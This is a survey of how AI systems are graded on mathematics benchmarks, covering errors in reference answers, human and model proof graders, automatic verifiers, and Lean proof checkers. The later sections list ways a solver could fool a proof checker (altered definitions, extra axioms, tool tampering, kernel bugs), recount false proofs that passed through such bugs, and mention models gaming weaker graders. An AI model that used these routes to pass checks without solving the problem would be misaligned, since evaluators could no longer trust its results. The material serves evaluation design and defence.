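Evidence on newer models is less direct. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has an almost perfect score on the hardest part of FrontierMath, but First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, reports that Astra solved 7 of 10 problems that required written proofs. ProofCouncil, a system that runs Astra with additional computing, solved 9. The two tests use different problems, and First Proof has only ten, so the gap between Astra's scores might come from harder problems rather than a weakness in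 writing proofs. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, reports that Astra scored only 3% on a set of problems that require machine-checked proofs, but mathematicians had not solved those problems either.

An older comparison has a similar limitation. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) note that o4-mini reportedly scored 99.5% on AIME 2025. On one of their tasks, writing machine-checked proofs in logic, it scored 6%, compared with 22% for o3. AIME scores don't predict performance on this task, but part of the difficulty may be the unfamiliar notation.

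### When the reference answer is wrong

Wrong reference answers cause the opposite problem to guessing, because the grader rejects correct responses. The features that make an answer hard to guess also make errors in the reference answer harder to notice. An expert can often see that a small, simple answer is wrong, but a slip in calculating a 20-digit number may produce a result that looks as plausible as the right one.

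FrontierMath turned out to have many more errors than its developers had thought. In October 2025, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and allowed for 10% in its estimates. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The revised version, released in June, addressed errors in 42%.

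| Part of FrontierMath | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Problems after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 (advanced undergraduate to early research level) | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 (the hardest research problems) | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |

If all these errors had made the reference answers wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 58% on the original version. The real limit was probably higher. When a problem lacks an assumption, for example, a solver may guess what the writer meant and still reach the reference answer.

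Given these errors, many of the problems that models failed to solve may have had wrong reference answers. By October 2025, models had collectively solved 57% of the problems at least once. Epoch AI estimated, after allowing for its assumed error rate, that about 20% were probably out of reach for the models of the time. The ten problems that stayed unsolved through 100 further attempts each are weaker evidence against guessing than they seemed, because even a correct guess would have been marked wrong if the reference answer was wrong.

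Scores were much higher after the revision, although the models had also improved. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on Tiers 1–3 and 38% on Tier 4 of the original version, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Claude Fable 5 scored 87% and 88% on the same tiers of the revised version, according to Epoch AI results reported in The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Corrections should raise the scores of all capable models without changing their order much, because a wrong reference answer penalises every model that solves the problem correctly.

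Large answers help evaluators look for errors. If several models independently submit the same 20-digit number and it differs from the reference answer, they are very unlikely to have agreed by chance. Either the reference answer is wrong or the models made the same mistake, perhaps by following the same false pattern, so a mathematician can concentrate on those problems.

### What near-perfect scores leave open

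OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives recent scores for the revised Tier 4. Two of the tier's 43 problems are public, and the main scores are for the other 41.

| Model | Score on Tier 4 (v2) | Approximate number solved out of 41 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.8% | 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | 34 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.2% | 30 |

Luck cannot explain much of these results. Suppose a model could solve 35 of the problems and had a 10% chance of correctly guessing the answer to each of the other six, ten times the intended maximum of 1%. It would get 40 or more right about once in 18,000 tests.

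A model can still get a high score by using a shortcut that works reliably. A model that can usually find the right formula from small cases will pass as often as one that can prove it, and repeating the test won't distinguish them. If the problems can be solved this way, the benchmark still measures something useful, but it doesn't establish that the model can justify its answers.

Access to the answers may also explain some scores. OpenAI funded the development of FrontierMath and can see part of it. In its report on GPT-5.4, Epoch AI stated that OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of the 290 non-public problems in Tiers 1–3 and 28 of the 48 in Tier 4. On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 52% on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% on the held-out problems. On Tier 4, it scored 25% and 55% respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the results don't show that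 access helped, but they don't rule out a moderate benefit. Anthropic's models score nearly 90% without this access.

For models this strong, the remaining mistakes in the benchmark matter more than lucky guesses. GPT-6 Astra missed only one of the 41 problems, and a single wrong reference answer left after the revision could explain that miss.

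## How reliably can written proofs be graded?

A solver who must submit a proof gains nothing from a lucky final answer. In the domino problem, for example, spotting the pattern in the first few counts would no longer be enough.

A program cannot grade a proof by comparing it with a stored one, because a theorem can have many valid proofs. A person or a language model has to read it, and a wrong argument can look right. For example, a flawed proof that there are infinitely many primes might multiply the first n primes together, add 1, and claim that the result is a prime larger than all of them. The conclusion is true and the argument resembles Euclid's, but the result is not always prime, since 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 + 1 is 30,031, which is 59 × 509. The proof can be repaired in one line, because every prime factor of the result must be missing from the original list. A grader has to spot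 the mistake and then decide whether it is serious enough to fail the proof.

Guessing almost never produces a valid proof, so undeserved passes depend mainly on the grader. If the grader passes a share f of flawed proofs, f replaces the guess rate g in the formula for the share of passes that are genuine.

### How often expert judges are wrong

For the Open Proof Corpus, Dekoninck and colleagues had 13 judges mark 5,062 model-written proofs as correct or incorrect. All the judges had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it. They had a reference solution where one was available, and they could decline to mark a proof that was too convoluted or outside their expertise.

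The estimate that each judge is wrong about 5% of the time comes from the roughly 10% of proofs that two judges marked independently, with 90.4% agreement. If each judge is wrong with probability p, and their mistakes are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²

This rearranges to 2p² − 2p + 0.096 = 0, which gives p = (1 − √0.808) / 2, or 0.05. (The other solution, 95%, would mean that the judges were nearly always wrong.)

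The judges' true error rate is higher if they tend to miss the same flaws, because two judges who make the same mistake still agree. Suppose 5% of the proofs contain a flaw that every judge misses. All the disagreements must then come from the other 95%, where solving the equation again gives an error rate of just over 5%. Each judge would be wrong about 10% of the time overall, twice the estimate, even though agreement would still be 90.4%.

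Most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error, and two judges may sometimes have overlooked the same one. For much of the project, the judges also saw a list of possible problems written by o4-mini, which could have drawn their attention to the same parts of a proof. Dekoninck and colleagues found no significant change in how often the judges agreed with o4-mini after they started seeing the lists, so any effect was probably small.

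The 5% figure is also misleading because overlooked errors lead judges to pass flawed proofs, not to fail valid ones. About 57% of the proofs in the corpus were marked incorrect. If every disagreement came from a judge passing one of these by mistake, each judge would pass about 9% of flawed proofs, nearly twice the overall error rate.

### Models as graders

Dekoninck and colleagues also tested language models on 292 proofs from the corpus. GPT-5 agreed with the human verdict on 89.3% of them, or 90.8% when they took the majority of five votes. The researchers compare this with the 90.4% for people and conclude that models grade about as well as humans.

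The comparison is reasonable, but all three figures measure agreement with human graders, who can be wrong. If each human verdict has a 5% chance of being wrong, and GPT-5's mistakes are independent of those, GPT-5 is wrong about 6% of the time on a single run. Even a perfect grader would agree with only 95% of the verdicts. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, therefore consider the test set unsuitable for comparing strong graders.

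They also show that a grader can do fairly well on it without following the mathematics. A small classifier that received only a numerical summary of each text was right 75% of the time, compared with 71% for Claude Sonnet 4. The classifier could exploit the fact that models often fail at geometry, and that OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, separate sections with three dashes. A crude rule based on those dashes and the word "triangle" scored 65%, but rejecting every proof would have scored 64%, because only 36% of the test proofs were correct. GPT-4.1 did worse than both, at 61%.

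Models tend to grade their own proofs less accurately than other models' proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same verdict as the human judges on 92% of o3's proofs but only 79% of its own. Subtle errors in Gemini's proofs may explain part of the gap, but three of the four models in this comparison were least accurate on their own proofs. An evaluator should therefore avoid using the same model to write and grade proofs.

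### When valid proofs are rare

On hard problems most attempts fail, so accuracy is a poor measure of a grader's usefulness. If one proof in 100 is valid, a grader that rejects everything is 99% accurate but never finds the valid one. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) proposes limiting how many valid proofs a grader may reject, then comparing graders by how many invalid proofs they catch.

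They also calculate how much work the grader leaves for people. Let v be the share of proofs that are valid, f the share of invalid proofs that the grader passes, and m the share of valid proofs that it rejects. For each valid proof that gets through, an expert has to read, on average,

1 + (1 − v)f / (v(1 − m))

proofs. With f = 10% and m = 5%, this comes to 1.1 proofs when half of the attempts are valid, but 11.4 when one in 100 is. The same grader is nearly sufficient in one setting and only a rough filter in the other.

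Mahdavi and colleagues tried to automate their own marking by asking GPT-5 to judge proofs. They used a much weaker model to generate 48 proofs of two hard problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). All 48 proofs contained critical errors, but GPT-5 accepted seven, a false positive rate of 14.6%. (The paper gives GPT-5's accuracy as 87.2%, but 41 out of 48 is 85.4%.) Two problems are too few to estimate the rate precisely.

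Neither showing GPT-5 a correct solution nor taking a majority of five verdicts solved the problem. Voting reduces random errors but can make consistent ones more frequent. If a grader accepts a flawed proof 20% of the time, a majority of five will accept it only 6% of the time, but if the grader accepts it 80% of the time, the majority will accept it 94% of the time. Nie and colleagues also found that the benefit of extra votes soon levelled off.

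A false positive rate like this is especially harmful when a system may keep submitting proofs until the grader accepts one. If each flawed proof had an independent 14.6% chance of passing, there would be a 98% chance that at least one of 24 passed. Failed attempts also seldom include a warning to the grader. In the Open Proof Corpus, only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions stated that the model could not solve the problem, and 109 of those came from o3.

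### Planted errors and generous marks

An evaluator who plants an error in a proof knows where it is and roughly how many marks it should lose. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) built Trojan-Bench this way in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*. They inserted subtle flaws, such as using a lemma without justification, into correct solutions to the six USAMO 2025 problems. The flaws were chosen to match particular deductions in the marking scheme. Two experts marked the resulting 48 solutions from 0 to 7.

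The researchers measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa. Like Scott's π, it corrects for chance agreement, but it also gives larger disagreements more weight, so a gap of two marks counts four times as much as a gap of one. The kappa between the experts was 0.76. They gave the same mark to 58% of the solutions and were within one mark on 85%.

None of the 14 models in the main comparison reached 0.70, even when given a correct solution and the marking scheme. Without either, the best score was 0.53. Several models also gave far too many marks. With all the marking materials, Kimi K2.5 awarded about 2.2 marks too many on average and Gemini 3 Pro about 1.4, while DeepSeek V4 Flash awarded slightly too few.

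Planted errors may differ from the ones models make naturally. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) studied natural errors in more than 1,300 proofs that five models wrote for university-level problems. Forty-eight experts marked the proofs from 0 to 1, with a pass at 0.9, and seven models then marked the same proofs. The table shows three of those seven models.

| Grader | Share of all proofs passed | Share passed of those the experts failed |
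|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 67.7% | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% |

DeepSeek-V3's overall pass rate was closest to the experts', but only because its wrong passes and wrong fails partly cancelled out. It failed 12.3% of the proofs that the experts had passed, and its verdict was wrong on about one proof in five overall. GPT-5.2 Pro was the strongest grader overall, but if its error rate stayed the same on a harder test where one proof in ten was valid, fewer than a quarter of the proofs it passed would be valid. Some of these errors are near misses, since a proof that deserves 0.75 counts as a false positive if the grader gives it 0.9.

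Gonzalez and colleagues describe model graders that reward proofs for looking rigorous. Human experts deducted marks for false premises, missing assumptions and broken chains of logic, while models often gave partial credit for a persuasive structure. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Max also gave slightly higher marks to proofs with denser mathematical typesetting. Models marked too high in some subjects and too low in others. On average, Llama's marks in combinatorics were 0.36 too high and DeepSeek-V3's marks in complex analysis were 0.14 too low, perhaps because DeepSeek-V3 penalised proofs for skipping routine steps that experts are happy to leave out.

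### Do rubrics and reference solutions help?

The choice of rubric, which lists what a proof must contain and how much each part is worth, made little difference to how closely GPT-5.2 Pro's marks matched those of experts. The correlation was 0.69 under a general rubric and 0.67 under a stricter one that penalised the use of advanced theorems without proof. Giving GPT-5 reference solutions also had little effect on its pass-or-fail verdicts in the Open Proof Corpus, where its accuracy was 89.3% without them and 89.0% with them.

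They helped more on Trojan-Bench, raising agreement by 0.06 on average. This is probably because its graders had to award marks out of 7, and the mathematics alone doesn't determine how many marks each step is worth. But some smaller models did worse with the extra material because they could not follow the solution they were given.

The instructions to the grader can matter more. Mahdavi and colleagues had one small model grade the same 204 competition proofs with three prompts. With the most lenient prompt, the model accepted nearly every correct proof, but only 18% of the proofs it accepted were correct. With the strictest, 58% of the accepted proofs were correct, but the model rejected 13% of the correct ones. An evaluator who reports a score from a model grader should therefore publish the prompt too.

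### Newer ways to use models

Nie and colleagues divide the grader's work into finding possible errors and checking them. Their system, OSVerify, works as follows:

1. One model splits the proof in two, then splits the parts again, until the pieces are small.
2. For the whole proof and for each piece, it lists anything that might be wrong.
3. A second model examines each alleged error several times and decides whether it is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the proof.
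4. The system rejects the proof if the second model is sufficiently confident that at least one error is serious.

Checking a claimed error is easier than searching a long proof for an unknown one. The researchers deliberately used weak models to imitate problems that are too hard for the grader to solve. When at most 5% of valid proofs could be rejected, ordinary voting by gpt-oss-120b caught 38% of invalid competition proofs, while OSVerify caught 70%, or 90% after extra training. The gains were smaller on research problems, where the figures were 36%, 58% and 62%, so even the trained system accepted more than a third of the invalid proofs. OSVerify also found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints that the researchers gave it, which shows that it can find errors in a paper that its authors had missed.

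Some evaluators grade proofs with several different models, hoping that they will not all make the same mistake. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) has four models from different developers review each solution independently. The 2026 IMO provided a test of this approach. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system that submitted six proofs after its own panel of model graders had accepted them. The official graders gave four of the proofs full marks and the other two one point out of seven each. A separate jury of models had also missed the errors in those two proofs and given them credit.

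People can also check a grader's work instead of grading the proofs themselves. For the same contest, *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) describes a scheme in which a model other than the solver audited each proof and three past IMO medallists reviewed the audits. This saves expert time, but a reviewer who relies on an audit may miss an error left out of it. A complete argument earned 7, and one with any essential step unproved earned 0. The flawed argument about primes would get 0 under this rule.

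### Refereeing proofs like journal papers

Research mathematics has no marking schemes, and few people may be qualified to judge a particular proof. First Proof began in February 2026 with ten problems and an online discussion instead of formal grading. According to the Harvard Mathematics Department, the organisers soon found some of the solutions nearly impossible to check.

In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) recruited thirty specialist referees, three for each of ten problems, to assess 39 submissions from four AI systems. Two or three referees read each submission without knowing which system had written it, and an editorial board used their reports to reach a single verdict: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject. The first two verdicts counted as passes, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing submission.

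Referees who were unsure how serious an error was had to ask whether they would trust another specialist to fix it without checking the correction. If so, the proof was classed as needing only minor revisions. The argument about primes would easily pass this test, but it would score 0 under AutoFyn's rule. A pass rate for written proofs is hard to interpret unless the reader knows which standard the graders applied.

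The referees found that solutions often explained routine steps in great detail but skimmed over the hardest ones, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments" or to papers that did not contain the claimed result. One submission tried to prove that the answer to a question was no when the correct answer is yes, and both referees rejected it.

Even specialists did not always agree. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) turned the reports into a test for model graders. It excluded one system's error-filled proofs and any remaining proofs on which the referees disagreed. That left 16 of the 39 proofs, so disagreement had removed at least 13. Not all of these disagreements were about whether the proof worked. On one submission, one referee found the solution essentially flawless, while the other asked for minor revisions because of the writing.

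A system could also pass by borrowing ideas. Three systems solved a geometry problem by adapting a proof already published by Richard Schwartz, who had set the problem. One of them followed his proof almost line by line in places without citing it. Schwartz had expected that a system might recognise his earlier work and adapt its argument to the new problem, so these passes are legitimate, but they are evidence only that a model can adapt a known proof.

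First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) explains that the third round, in October 2026, scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that incorrect solutions could receive negative marks, while blank answers and openly partial ones received zero for correctness. Negative marking discourages guessing, as it does in other tests, and takes account of the time referees lose on a bad proof.

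### What grading costs

Expert grading time now costs much more than the proofs. In the third round, GPT-6 Astra attempted all ten problems for $36, according to First Proof. Thirty experts met for two days to grade the five systems' work. The table compares the cost of the main methods, with averages calculated from the published totals.

| Method | Approximate cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
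| One model | $118 for GPT-5 to grade 292 competition proofs, or 40 cents each (Dekoninck and colleagues) | Accepts persuasive errors |
| Several votes or several models | The cost of one run multiplied by the number of runs | Repeats mistakes that the graders share |
| Reference solution and marking scheme | The time of someone who can solve the problem and divide up the marks | Unavailable for unsolved problems, and of little help with pass-or-fail verdicts |
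| Olympiad judges | 13 people for four weeks, or about 20 proofs per judge per working day (Dekoninck and colleagues) | Miss some errors, perhaps the same ones |
| University-level experts | More than 1,000 hours for some 1,300 proofs, or about 45 minutes each (Gonzalez and colleagues) | Too slow for repeated testing |
| Journal-style refereeing | 30 specialists for two days for 39 submissions, or up to a day and a half of expert time each (Abouzaid and colleagues) | Very few problems per round |

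Cheaper grading methods, such as grading by a model, work best when mistakes do little harm, as when a developer wants quick feedback on many attempts. For a published claim that a model has solved a hard problem, a sensible compromise is to use models to filter out proofs with obvious errors and have specialists read the rest. The specialists should also read a random sample of the rejected proofs to estimate how many were valid. A solver can spare graders much of this work by submitting a machine-checked proof instead.

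## What can still go wrong when a program checks the answer?

When a program tests the mathematics directly, confident prose does not affect the mark, and the program can mark thousands of attempts at little cost. It also needs no reference answer, so evaluators can set unsolved problems, whose solutions no model can have memorised.

Two answer formats let a program check the answer. In one, the model constructs an object and a verifier tests it. In the other, the model writes a formal proof and a proof checker such as Lean examines every step.

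### Objects that are hard to find but easy to test

Some mathematical objects take years to find but only seconds to check, a difference that *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) calls the generator-verifier gap. One such object, a three-dimensional counterexample, refuted the Jacobian conjecture in July 2026. The conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to turn a point's coordinates into new ones. According to the conjecture, if a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. A map that has such a determinant but sends two different points to the same place refutes this, and checking such a map takes only algebra. The announcement of the counterexample credited the model Claude Fable with work that led to it. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) verified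 the map with the proof assistant Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

FrontierMath: Open Problems, Epoch AI's set of unsolved research problems, also relies on answers being easier to check than to find. Epoch AI released the first 14 problems, and Adamczewski and Bloom put the later total at 50. Mathematicians propose problems that have resisted serious attempts, and these fall into four tiers, from "moderately interesting" to "breakthrough". One problem asks for a polynomial of degree 23 whose roots have a pattern of symmetries known as M23. A program can quickly test a candidate, but no known technique can find one, even with a large and highly optimised search.

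Epoch AI retires each problem once someone solves it, because later models could look up the solution. It therefore reports which problems AI has solved instead of percentage scores.

*Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* introduces HorizonMath, a benchmark that began with 113 mostly unsolved problems. Some require an exact formula for a number, some a better solution to an optimisation problem, and others an object that may not exist.

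### When passing the test falls short of a proof

Some of Epoch AI's problems ask for a construction that works for every whole number, and no program can test every case. The solver instead submits an algorithm, and the verifier runs it on a set of challenge numbers. Epoch AI chooses numbers that have no known construction and are too large for a search to succeed. Passing is strong evidence of a general method, but a rule can hold for many cases and then fail. For example, the formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime for every n from 0 to 39, but for n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41.

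Epoch AI accepts this kind of evidence because doing so lets the benchmark include many more problems. A solution enters the headline count only after a mathematician has confirmed it.

On HorizonMath's formula problems, the verifier can accept a wrong formula. It compares the decimal value of a submitted formula with a reference value calculated to high precision, and two different numbers can agree to many places. For instance, e^(π√163) differs from the whole number 262,537,412,640,768,744 by less than a trillionth. Such near misses are rare, and a verifier can compare more digits, but agreement to any finite number of digits doesn't prove that a formula is correct. HorizonMath describes accepted formulas as "best regarded as conjectures until proven", as Adamczewski and Bloom point out.

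Comparing more digits doesn't stop a solver from getting the value without finding the formula. If the task is to find the formula π²/6 for an infinite sum, a model could add up the terms by computer and submit 1.644934… to as many places as the verifier compares. It could also submit code that solves an equation numerically to get the same value. Both would pass, because the verifier checks only the value. HorizonMath therefore uses a language model to reject hard-coded constants and numerical root-finding, which brings back some of the weaknesses of model graders.

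Brute force also remains possible. Epoch AI chose problems that search alone is unlikely to solve, but nobody has made an industrial-scale attempt on most of them. Epoch AI acknowledges that a company could run a well-designed search on a supercomputer for a month and solve a problem with less insight than expected. It also warns that a verifier may accept an object that falls short of what the problem's contributor intended.

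Epoch AI sells access to the verifiers, and as of July 2026 OpenAI was the only buyer. A buyer can test as many candidate answers as it likes, which makes a verifier's flaws easier to find, whether by accident or on purpose.

### Problems that may have no solution

A verifier that checks whether an object works cannot confirm that no such object exists. If a problem asks for something impossible, the verifier will reject every response, including a correct proof of impossibility. The object may also exist but be too large for the program to check. Epoch AI estimates, from rough guesses about each problem, that at least 10% of its problems are very likely unsolvable and that the share is probably below 40%.

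Unsolvable problems in a test make failures hard to interpret. If 25% of the problems have no solution and a model can solve half of the others, it will fail on 62.5% of the problems, and 40% of those failures will be on the unsolvable ones.

Epoch AI left out problems that mathematicians expect to be impossible, such as finding a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis. It kept important problems on which they were divided, including one that amounts to disproving the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. Under this conjecture, any smooth four-dimensional space that matches the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly. If the conjecture is true, no submission to that problem can pass.

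An internal OpenAI model disproved the four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in six papers released on 4 December 2026. 新智元's *王炸！OpenAI官宣攻克四维庞加莱猜想，难度比肩黎曼猜想* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that the Lean proof of the central result passed its compilation and axiom checks. The Lean proof does not cover some of the papers' other results, such as the existence of infinitely many counterexamples.

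The disproof shows that the object Epoch AI asked for exists, but that may not be enough to pass. Under Epoch AI's published rules, a verifier has to accept a solution before a mathematician confirms it, and an existence proof does not always produce the object in a form that a program can read. But if an AI proves that the object cannot exist and mathematicians accept the proof, Epoch AI will still mark the problem as solved by AI.

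Verifiers can also reject correct answers. Epoch AI withdrew two problems in July 2026 because their verifiers "would not detect correct solutions with high enough fidelity". Epoch AI tests each verifier on related problems with known solutions, but a verifier that passes may still mishandle a new kind of solution.

### How a proof checker works

Most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement rather than for an object. A solver can answer these with a formal proof, which *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines as a proof checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A computer usually does the checking because there are so many steps.

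Marking a Lean proof depends on three parts. The formal statement is the claim to prove, written in Lean's language. The axioms are the assumptions that a proof may use without proving them. The kernel is the small program that checks whether each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by the permitted rules.

A model can find the steps of a proof by any method, including trial and error or Lean's automated tools. The tools don't have to be reliable, because Lean's kernel checks the finished proof.

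The kernel alone is not enough when a solver might cheat. FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark of unsolved problems posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős, checks proofs with a tool called Comparator. The organisation that develops Lean maintains Comparator and designed it to withstand deliberate cheating. Comparator takes the evaluator's own copy of the statement and the solver's submission, and blocks several kinds of false pass that Adamczewski and Bloom describe.

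| Attempted shortcut | Example | How the checker blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a different statement | Proving the claim only for even numbers | The statement must be identical to the evaluator's copy |
| Altering a definition | Redefining "prime" so that the claim becomes trivial | Every definition behind the statement must match the evaluator's copy |
| Assuming the result | Adding the conjecture as an axiom, or leaving a gap in the proof | The proof may use only Lean's three standard axioms |
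| Tampering with the tools | Changing the solver's own copy of Lean or its library | Only the proof's source text leaves the solver's workspace, and a clean copy of Lean checks it |
| Interfering during checking | Including code that tries to change the verdict | The submission runs in an isolated sandbox, and Comparator decides the verdict outside it |
| Skipping the check | Adding a step that the kernel has never examined | Comparator sends the whole proof through the kernel again |

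An invalid proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows why the list of axioms matters. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes the invalid proof, which is very short and which Lean appeared to accept because of a bug outside the kernel. The security company found the bug while using GPT-5.6 to review code. The proof's list of axioms contained one extra entry, which showed that it relied on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel, so Comparator would have rejected it.

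### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Comparator checks that the solver proved the evaluator's statement, but it cannot check that the statement expresses the intended problem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean accepts as well-formed. This version covers all natural numbers, which in Lean include zero, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample.

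Because the faulty statement is false, the task would be impossible if the evaluation accepted only proofs. But FrontierMath Erdős also accepts disproofs, since nobody knows which of its conjectures are true. With an error like this, a model could therefore get credit for solving a famous open problem by disproving the faulty version in one line.

An error in the formal statement of a problem can also make a trivial proof look like a major result. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately misstated Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The misstated version required only that subtracting the target from the sum of two primes gives zero. Lean's subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 6 − 20 equals 0, and the primes 3 and 3 work for every even target from 6 upwards.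 All six kernels on the online version of Comparator accepted the proof. Karazoupis then checked 999,998 targets with exact arithmetic, and 3 + 3 equalled only one of them, the number 6.

A mathematician who knows Lean can usually catch such mistakes in a short statement. Testing a few cases also helps, and here the target 20 revealed the fault. Long statements are much harder to review. According to Xena, a recent machine-checked classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena argues that the best evidence for the statement is that the system proved it, presumably because a mistake in so many definitions would tend to make the claim false. This reasoning doesn't work for an open problem, because a surprising proof or disproof may be either a discovery or a sign of a bad statement.

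Readers can also overestimate what a Lean file proves. Xena examined a collection of results that OpenAI released in October 2026. For about 38 of the 290 that came with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claimed to settle a question open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code was one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, so counting all 290 as machine-checked solutions would be the reader's mistake.

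In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) separate two tasks that people often confuse. In the first, experts have already translated a theorem faithfully into Lean, and the AI may give any Lean proof of it. In the second, the AI must translate a whole text into Lean, including its argument, without changing the meaning. They prove that no computer program can resolve the ambiguities in mathematical prose in every case. They also argue that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, does not correspond to the written proof.

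Their result concerns mathematical writing in general and does not prevent an expert from checking one short statement. For a benchmark with a fixed formal statement, only the first task matters. The Lean proof can take a completely different route from the solver's written argument and still deserve a pass, so a pass is not evidence that the written argument is sound.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

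Even when the theorem is stated correctly, the kernel that checks the proof can be wrong. According to the Collatz conjecture, any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the conjecture, and Lean accepted it.

The proof was invalid but had passed because of a bug in the kernel. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. In standard logic anything follows from a contradiction, so a solver who knew of the bug could have "proved" any statement. The bug also affected Comparator, according to the release notes (Lean, 2026). The developers pushed a fix within an hour of the report (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*).

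The disproof had also passed nanoda, an independent checker written in another programming language. Nanoda did not have Lean's bug, but the disproof exploited a different one. Nanoda's developers had fixed that bug about a week before the report on Lean, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the disproof. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the model had seen the report on nanoda. A public bug report could therefore contaminate an evaluation by telling a model how to pass without solving the problem.

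This was not the only case. Lean's August 2026 release notes list five definite soundness bugs (bugs that let the kernel accept a false proof), two of which affected Comparator. A month later, Lean's developers blocked three more ways to get a false proof accepted, all found by Daniel Selsam of OpenAI using the company's internal models. These three required deliberately constructed input, so an honest solver would be very unlikely to hit any of them by accident.

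### What do independent checkers add?

A second checker helps most when it does not share the first one's mistakes. Suppose a solver has a 10% chance of finding a usable bug in each of two checkers. If the bugs are unrelated and the solver can combine them in one proof, the chance of fooling both is 1%. If the second checker copies the first one's design, the chance could be close to 10%. Another checker, lean4lean, shared the Collatz bug because its developers ported the faulty part from the official kernel.

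Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, doubted that rechecking proofs was worthwhile. Writing two days after the Collatz fix, he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Storing complete proofs for others to recheck also uses a lot of memory, and he argued that this encourages designers to put more into the kernel, where bugs do the most harm.

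Later evidence mostly favours rechecking. De Moura, who created Lean, reported on 1 August that nanoda caught all the further mistakes that Selsam had found in the kernel by then. Results for the three routes closed in September were mixed. Nanoda caught both false proofs that an OpenAI agent built from the first bug, but it accepted a false proof that used the second. The third bug was in the software that the official kernel runs on, so it did not affect checkers built without that software.

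Developers have since started to prove that the checkers are correct. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean now comes with four additional kernels. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, and proved under close human supervision that its algorithm can never accept a contradiction. The official Lean kernel checked this proof, which assumes that standard set theory is consistent. The compiler that turns con-leche into a working program could still have bugs, so con-leche's developer also used AI to produce a version in another language, and a false proof would have to get past both versions.

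Breitner, who supervised this work, reports in *Riemann con leche* (2026) not having seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug without being asked to. That is encouraging, but models have gamed weaker graders, and they are now good at finding this kind of bug. An evaluator who marks untrusted proofs should use several current checkers, since running them takes little compute compared with solving the problems. Extra checkers don't help when the problem is misstated; all six kernels accepted the false version of Goldbach's conjecture.

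### Two benchmarks, two ways to check

Epoch AI uses Lean in FrontierMath Erdős but not in FrontierMath: Open Problems. The Open Problems team wanted to include problems that are hard to express in Lean, and to measure mathematical ability separately from the ability to write formal proofs. It also feared that Lean might contain "inscrutable bugs" that models could exploit. The Collatz case showed that this last concern was justified, in the same month that the full benchmark launched.

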